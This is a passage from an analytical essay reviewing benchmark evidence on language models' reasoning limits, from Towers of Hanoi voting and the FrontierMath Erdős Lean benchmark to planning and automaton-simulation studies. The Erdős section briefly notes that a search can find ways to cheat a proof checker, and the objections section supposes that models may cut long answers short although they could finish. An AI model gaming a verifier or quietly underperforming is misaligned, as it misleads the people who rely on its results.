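The formula assumes that every step has the same accuracy and that errors are independent. These assumptions were nearly true here. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. But a few steps in the full run were much harder than the rest, and one needed 18 votes. In the wrong replies to that step, the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one and tried to put another disk on it. If more than half of the replies had contained this mistake, voting would probably have confirmed it, and that one wrong move would have spoiled the whole solution.

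To make shared mistakes rarer, the system discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About 10% of replies longer than 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones. Discarding the long or misformatted replies reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The researchers put the hardest part of the solution, the full strategy, in every prompt. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn and to make the only other legal move in between. They also decided in advance what counts as a step. The result shows that a cheap model can carry out a known procedure with almost perfect reliability, but the model did not have to find it.

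Cognizant (2025), the company whose laboratory built the system, presents it as a way to scale reliability instead of model size. That is fair for tasks that people already know how to divide into small steps with answers that can be compared exactly. Meyerson and colleagues say it is still an open question which important tasks can be divided this way. They made a first attempt at letting models do the dividing, in which the models split up multiplications and voted on each split. The system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and 95% of those with six digits.

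### Open problems with a proof checker

Lean is close to a perfect verifier for mathematical proofs, provided that the formal statement matches the intended one. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom used Lean to test AI systems on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician famous for his open questions, posed or popularised all of them. Bloom chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult, and a system had to prove or disprove each one in Lean.

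A search over many attempts can also find a way to cheat, so the checker has to guard against that. The system works in one isolated environment and sends only the text of its proof to another. There, a program called Comparator confirms that the proof proves exactly the original statement and adds no assumptions, then rechecks every step with Lean's core.

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the test, reports the first results. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

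One attempt involves much more than one sample, because the system can write programs, start helper agents and run Lean as often as its budget allows, so it can correct a proof after each error message. Astra's attempts could also exceed the $300 limit, because the software calculated their cost at an older model's lower prices. Its failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom left out a third success because it had cost $405.

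Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with more money or a different set-up. Over all attempts it settled five conjectures:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

These results are as uneven as those on SWE-bench Lite. Astra settled two of the conjectures every time, so its score of 3% was not its chance on each one. More attempts helped with conjectures 548 and 571. If the true chance for each was one in three per attempt, Astra would solve it 70% of the time with three attempts and 98% with ten. For the 56 others, the average chance per attempt was probably below 2%. That is weak evidence about any one of them, because a conjecture with a 20% chance would remain unsettled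 after three attempts about half of the time.

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about eleven times as much as the official run, and produced two and a half times as many solutions. It is unclear how much of the gain came from repetition, because many of the extra attempts also had larger budgets. Three of the five conjectures were settled only in attempts that cost more than $300, so Astra may have needed longer attempts as well as more of them.

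Lean also makes the task harder than it would be on paper. When an OpenAI model solved another of Erdős's problems, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. A system may therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before it can write the argument in Lean. This lowers the system's score but doesn't cause any wrong proof to be accepted.

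Adamczewski and Bloom also describe an earlier search by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who ran a Lean agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems in a public collection. The agent settled nine statements, but the collection included easier variants and parts of problems, and the nine clearly settled only four complete problems. A count of solved statements is hard to interpret unless we also know how difficult they were and how many attempts they took.

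Failure within a fixed budget was a poor predictor of what other systems could do soon afterwards. According to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October 2026. OpenAI had settled many of them at once that month when it released more than 700 proofs.

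## How have the impossibility claims fared against reasoning models and agents?

Since 2022, critics have repeatedly cited failed tasks as evidence that language models cannot multiply, plan or reason. Newer models can do most of these tasks at the sizes the critics first tested, but many still fail at larger sizes. The theorems about a single forward pass explain hardly any of the failures, because in most cases the models could write a reasoning trace and a short procedure for the task was well known.

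### Multiplication

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply whole numbers. It got 59% of the products right when both numbers had three digits, and 4% when both had four. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It did well on numbers of the same length as those in its training examples but failed on longer ones, even when the examples included the working. Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers match pieces of calculations they have seen before instead of learning the method. Like LeCun, they argued that errors compound exponentially as a task gets longer.

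In 2024 the computer scientist Yuntian Deng found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, could multiply numbers of up to nine digits with reasonable accuracy, while GPT-4o struggled beyond four. A few months later, o3-mini managed about 13 digits. Dziri and colleagues were right about the models they tested, and later models still failed at some length, but that length increased quickly.

Another experiment from 2024 shows that the number of layers was not the obstacle. Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, on multiplications with every step written out, then gradually removed the steps. The resulting model multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any intermediate steps. With ordinary training, it could not get past four digits. Choi also co-wrote *Faith and Fate*.

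### Planning

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tests whether models can find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues reported that GPT-4 produced valid plans only about 12% of the time, averaged across several kinds of problem. Models did even worse when the researchers replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words but left the rules unchanged.

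Kambhampati and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds in 2024 that a language model cannot do principled reasoning on its own, because it spends about the same time on each token however hard the problem is. Like Sikka and Sikka, they treated a limit on each token as a limit on the whole answer.

Later that year the group tested an early version of o1, and the results went against its earlier ones. The model solved 97.8% of the problems with three to five blocks and 52.8% of the disguised versions. But it solved only about 24% of larger problems, with up to 20 blocks and at least 20 steps. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp compared GPT-5 with LAMA, a conventional planning program, on problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA. Disguising the names still lowered GPT-5's score, but by less than for earlier models.

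None of this suggests a limit on computation. If there is room on the table, one can always solve a block-stacking problem by taking every stack apart and then building the new ones, which moves each block at most twice. Disguising the names doesn't change the number of steps, so circuit depth cannot explain why models do worse when the names are disguised. The models had evidently learned something that depended on familiar words.

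Kambhampati now accepts that reasoning models can work but doubts that their traces describe how, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). His hypothesis is that a model retrieves and combines text similar to its training examples, and that writing a trace makes the right text easier to retrieve. Because this hypothesis is about how the model finds its answer, a high score cannot refute it. He also credits some of current systems' success to the ordinary software around the models, which guides them and checks their output. His group recommended such combinations in 2024.

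### The Apple study

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published the most widely cited study of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They wanted problems that were unlikely to be in the training data and whose difficulty they could raise in small steps, so they chose four puzzles: the Towers of Hanoi, River Crossing, Checker Jumping and Blocks World. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to change sides without moving backwards. In Blocks World, the model has to merge two stacks of blocks into one that alternates between them.

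The study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning traces, and DeepSeek R1, which writes a trace, with DeepSeek V3, which does not. It also tested o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model answered every puzzle 25 times, mostly with a limit of 64,000 tokens. A program replayed each list of moves and rejected it at the first illegal one.

| Puzzle | Length of the shortest solution | Size at which reasoning models failed |
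|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi, n disks | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | About 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping, n of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing, n pairs | 11 moves for 3 pairs | Mostly from 3 pairs |
| Blocks World, n blocks | Roughly proportional to n | By 30 blocks |

On the smallest puzzles, models without traces matched or outperformed reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Traces helped on medium-sized puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to zero on the largest ones.

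Two other results attracted as much attention. The models wrote longer traces as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which they failed, the traces became shorter, even though most of the token budget was unused. This effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. The models also failed at about the same sizes when the prompt included a procedure for solving the Towers of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

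Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, asked in the title of a newsletter post whether the study was "a knockout blow for LLMs". He took it as support for his view that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it. He also argued that language models are no substitute for conventional algorithms, and he was right that a model is a poor replacement for a ten-line program that solves the Towers of Hanoi. But an agent can write and run that program, so we can learn little from the result about what agents can do.

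### How much of the collapse comes from small errors

A sudden drop to zero looks as if the model's method stops working at some size. On the Towers of Hanoi, however, a small and constant error rate would produce almost the same drop, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks. If every move is equally likely to be right, this corresponds to an accuracy of 99.3% per move. The same accuracy gives these predictions for other sizes:

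| Disks | Moves | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% (measured) |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

R1 solved none of the nine-disk puzzles. If each attempt had a 3% chance of success, all 25 would fail about 43% of the time, so this result needs no further explanation. At the same error rate per move, half of the attempts on a large puzzle would contain a mistake by about move 104. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first mistake with ten disks typically came within about the first 100 moves.

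Small errors do not explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. In River Crossing with three pairs, the first mistake could come as early as move 4. That puzzle needs very little computation because six people and a boat have at most 128 possible positions. In one trace for the two-pair version, the model restates the safety rule and then misapplies it. It sends both actors across the river and treats the move as a violation, although the move is legal because both agents stay behind.

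Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them. They add that how difficult a problem is for a model depends more on the solutions the model has learned than on the problem's computational complexity. That is a sensible reading of their data, but it weakens the study as evidence for a limit of the architecture.

The experiment with procedures in the prompt is also weaker evidence than it seems. The procedure for Checker Jumping was to try every legal move and go back after a dead end, so a model that followed it still had to search. The procedure for the Towers of Hanoi is in many textbooks, so the models probably knew it already.

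### Objections, and errors in the objections

Within days of the study's release, Alex Lawsen posted a comment written with the help of Claude Opus. His three main objections were that the Towers of Hanoi answers were too long for the output limit, that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models could solve large Hanoi puzzles if asked for a program instead of a list of moves.

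The second objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the original study marked models wrong for failing an impossible task. The first objection was based on a mistaken estimate that the length of the answer grows with the square of the number of moves. The answer lists each move only once, so its length grows in proportion to the number of moves. A solution for eight disks takes a few thousand tokens, far below the limit. Lawsen later said that he had meant the comment as a joke and that it contained errors.

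In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Their main results stayed the same, because the models had already failed at smaller sizes. The largest remaining Hanoi puzzle, with 12 disks, is still a doubtful case, because the prompt required models to include in the trace the complete list of moves for every solution they considered. At ten tokens per move, writing the 12-disk solution once in the trace and once in the answer takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000.

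The revised version also tests whether random sampling of tokens caused the failures. When R1 always picked the most probable token, it failed at about the same sizes or earlier. Random sampling therefore did not cause the failures, although a model can still make mistakes without it.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out a long procedure itself rather than write a program to do it, as a teacher might ask students to integrate by hand although software can do it. That is a fair purpose, but it means the results apply to a model working alone, not to an agent with a code interpreter.

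The traces may also be shorter because models stop before finishing the task. The comment cited outputs that described the pattern and then stopped, with a note that the full list would be too long. A model that has learned to avoid very long answers might do this even if it could finish the list. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only answers in the required format, which probably removed outright refusals from the accuracy figures but not incomplete lists.

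### Reruns with other models

In July 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the Apple researchers' puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for the Towers of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time to avoid long answers, and the models still ran into trouble at around eight disks. This supports the Apple researchers against the objection about token limits. When the team used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the models solved versions with more than 100 pairs, which contradicts the Apple researchers' account of that puzzle.

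*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models without tools on nine puzzles, each with five or six levels of difficulty. The puzzles included three from the Apple study, SAT, Sudoku, graph colouring and Rubik's Cube. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also in the Apple study, did much worse.

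On River Crossing, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed reliable throughout, so this failure had largely disappeared in the strongest models of late 2025. On the Towers of Hanoi, all six models solved the first two levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed the fourth level but solved SAT problems up to the sixth. A general limit on reasoning length would not produce such an uneven pattern.

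Utsho and colleagues argue that a model using a genuine algorithm should get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse is a sign of shallow pattern matching. Their own formula for the Towers of Hanoi contradicts this. If accuracy is a constant 99.9% per move, the formula gives a success rate of 88% for seven disks, 36% for ten and 2% for twelve, although the method never changes.

Some of their scores are also hard to interpret. An answer counts as a collapse if software cannot read it or the model does not finish within its token budget, so a formatting error can look like a reasoning failure. That may be why four of the six models failed even the easiest Sudoku. On Checker Jumping, the published checking procedure accepts a jump over a checker of the same colour, which the rules forbid, so some answers marked correct may be wrong.

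Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the Apple results were "wrong". He blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete and said that models "starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue". The article gives no test results to support this, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. OpenAI also sells the models, but his claim is plausible given how much models had improved at River Crossing by late 2025. If he is right, a change in training removed the problem, so it was never a limit of transformers.

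Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the Apple study exposed an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps a model has learned to follow. His reading fits both the old failures and the progress since. Newer models can follow more steps, though progress has been uneven. With careful engineering, Meyerson and colleagues extended the limit to a million Tower of Hanoi moves, using a system that voted on each move.

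### Searching a large network

The Apple puzzles have very long solutions or unusual rules. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoided both by asking models to find a route through a network of one-way links. The prompt lists the links in random order. For example, given 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3, the model has to get from 5 to 6.

The measure of difficulty is lookahead, the number of rounds of search needed to choose the right first step. In the example, the first round reaches 4 and 3. The second reaches 1 and 6 and shows that 3 was the right choice, so the lookahead is two. The average lookahead was below two in an older test of the same skill, which had seemed almost solved because o3-mini scored 99% and R1 scored 96%.

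On the new problems, lookahead ranged from 2 to 800. The accuracy of R1 and o3-mini fell sharply at a lookahead of about 100 to 200, and at smaller lookaheads if the starting point had more branches. The larger o3, tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, solved 10% of the problems with two branches and none with more. When the researchers turned the links into sentences such as "everyone who is A is B" and asked for the next step of a proof, R1 and o3 began to fail at a lookahead between 10 and 64.

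The reasoning models rarely reached their token limit, and here too their responses became shorter on the hardest problems. The answer is only a list of points, so the models cannot have shortened their responses to avoid writing out thousands of moves. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 of the traces in which R1 wrongly concluded that no route existed. In 15 of them, R1 had overlooked a link that was in the prompt. Missing a link makes a branch look like a dead end, which may also partly explain why the traces were short.

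Overlooking links is a problem of reliability. To search two branches to a depth of 100, a model has to look up about 200 links, and even with 99.5% accuracy per lookup, it would find them all only 37% of the time. In a further test on single, unbranched chains, the models still failed on long chains when the links were listed in random order, but were nearly perfect when the links were listed in the order of the route. Both versions have the same number of steps, so the difference must come from finding each link in the text.

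These failures may matter in practice, but it is uncertain how often. In a large network of facts from Wikidata, about 99% of pairs of points have a lookahead below 100. Mathematical proofs look more likely to cause failures. Half of those in one collection have more than about 16 lines, and Rameshkumar and colleagues treat the number of lines as similar to lookahead. The comparison is rough because a line in a proof may follow directly from the one before it, without any search. R1, o3-mini and o3 are also several generations old.

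### Simulating simple machines

Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested whether models can imitate a machine step by step. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks patterns by the kind of machine needed to recognise them. Regular languages need only a fixed number of states, context-free languages also need a stack, context-sensitive languages need a tape as long as the input, and the top level needs an unlimited tape. In a typical task, one of 115, the model must run a machine on a short string such as "abba" and report the final state, the number of steps and the number of marks on the tape. An answer counts only if every part is right.

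None of the 12 models did well. The best, o3, got 27.8% right, compared with 20.0% for GPT-5 and 18.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dong and colleagues say that performance strictly follows the hierarchy, but their own results do not show this:

| Level | o3 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 33.3% | 25.0% | 5.8% |
| Context-free, deterministic | 20.7% | 6.9% | 18.3% |
| Context-free, non-deterministic | 28.6% | 19.0% | 21.9% |
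| Context-sensitive | 25.0% | 21.4% | 9.1% |
| Unlimited tape | 21.7% | 21.7% | 9.5% |

GPT-5 did three times as well on the top level as on the simplest tasks with a stack, and DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on the lowest level. Theory gives no reason to expect scores to fall steadily as the level rises. The hierarchy classifies patterns over strings of every length, but each task here is a short run of one machine. Running a machine with an unlimited tape for 20 steps is no harder in principle than running a simple one for 20 steps.

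Some of the low scores may come from unclear questions. In the sample task that Dong and colleagues print, two different rules apply to the same state and symbol. According to a comment in the marking code, context determines which one to use, but a model that follows the printed rules literally has no way to choose between them.

Dong and colleagues describe the limit they found as a barrier of efficiency, not an absolute one. When they sampled 32 answers per question from DeepSeek V3.1, at least one was right for 39.1% of the questions, compared with 12.5% for a single answer. Each doubling of the number of samples added about five percentage points. They estimate that reaching 90% would take more than 10,000 samples per question and a perfect verifier. An ordinary program solves each task in less than a millisecond, which is a good reason to let an agent run one.

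### Success in mathematics

Over the same period, models became much better at solving problems that are far harder for people. Soon after the Apple study appeared, reasoning models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao then used AI to rediscover or improve the solutions to 67 problems from several fields of mathematics.

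In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model also solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model found the proof through its own reasoning, without a proof checker such as Lean. OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the trace, which two experts prepared with the help of another model, so outsiders cannot tell how many steps the model needed or how many were wrong.

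These successes refute some predictions, such as that a language model could never produce original mathematics, but they do not refute any of the theorems. The theorem about the five cups, for example, does not cover a model that writes a long trace. Even a model that tracked 1,000 shuffles in a single pass would not contradict it, because the theorem allows success at any particular length. Only an error in the proof, or a proof that TC0 and NC1 are equal, would overturn the conclusion.

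How hard people find a task is also a poor guide to how much computation it needs. Adding 10,000 numbers takes thousands of steps but no insight, while a proof that nobody found for decades may depend on a single unexpected idea. A model can therefore find such a proof and still make a mistake in a long sum, and that mistake is no evidence that the proof is wrong or that the model copied it.

### The record so far

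| Claim | Original evidence | Later or contrary evidence | Likely cause of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers cannot learn to multiply long numbers (Dziri and colleagues) | GPT-4 got 4% right with four digits | o1 managed about nine digits, and GPT-2 Small learned nine without written steps | Training |
| Language models cannot plan (Kambhampati's group) | GPT-4 solved about 12% of problems | GPT-5 roughly equalled a conventional planner | Training, including reliance on familiar words |
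| Agents cannot do tasks that need more operations than one pass (Sikka and Sikka) | A count of operations in one pass | Agents run thousands of passes | None shown, because the count leaves out the answer |
| Reasoning collapses on larger puzzles (Shojaee and colleagues) | Failure at 8 or 9 Hanoi disks and 3 river-crossing pairs | GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were reliable on River Crossing, but most models still failed harder Hanoi levels | Accumulated errors, misapplied rules and possibly giving up |
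| Reasoning models fail on deep searches (Rameshkumar and colleagues) | Sharp drop at a lookahead of about 100 to 200 | Nearly perfect on chains with the links in order | Unreliable lookups in long text |
| Models cannot reliably simulate formal machines (Dong and colleagues) | The best model got 27.8% right | Accuracy kept rising with more samples and a perfect verifier | Errors in execution and perhaps unclear questions |
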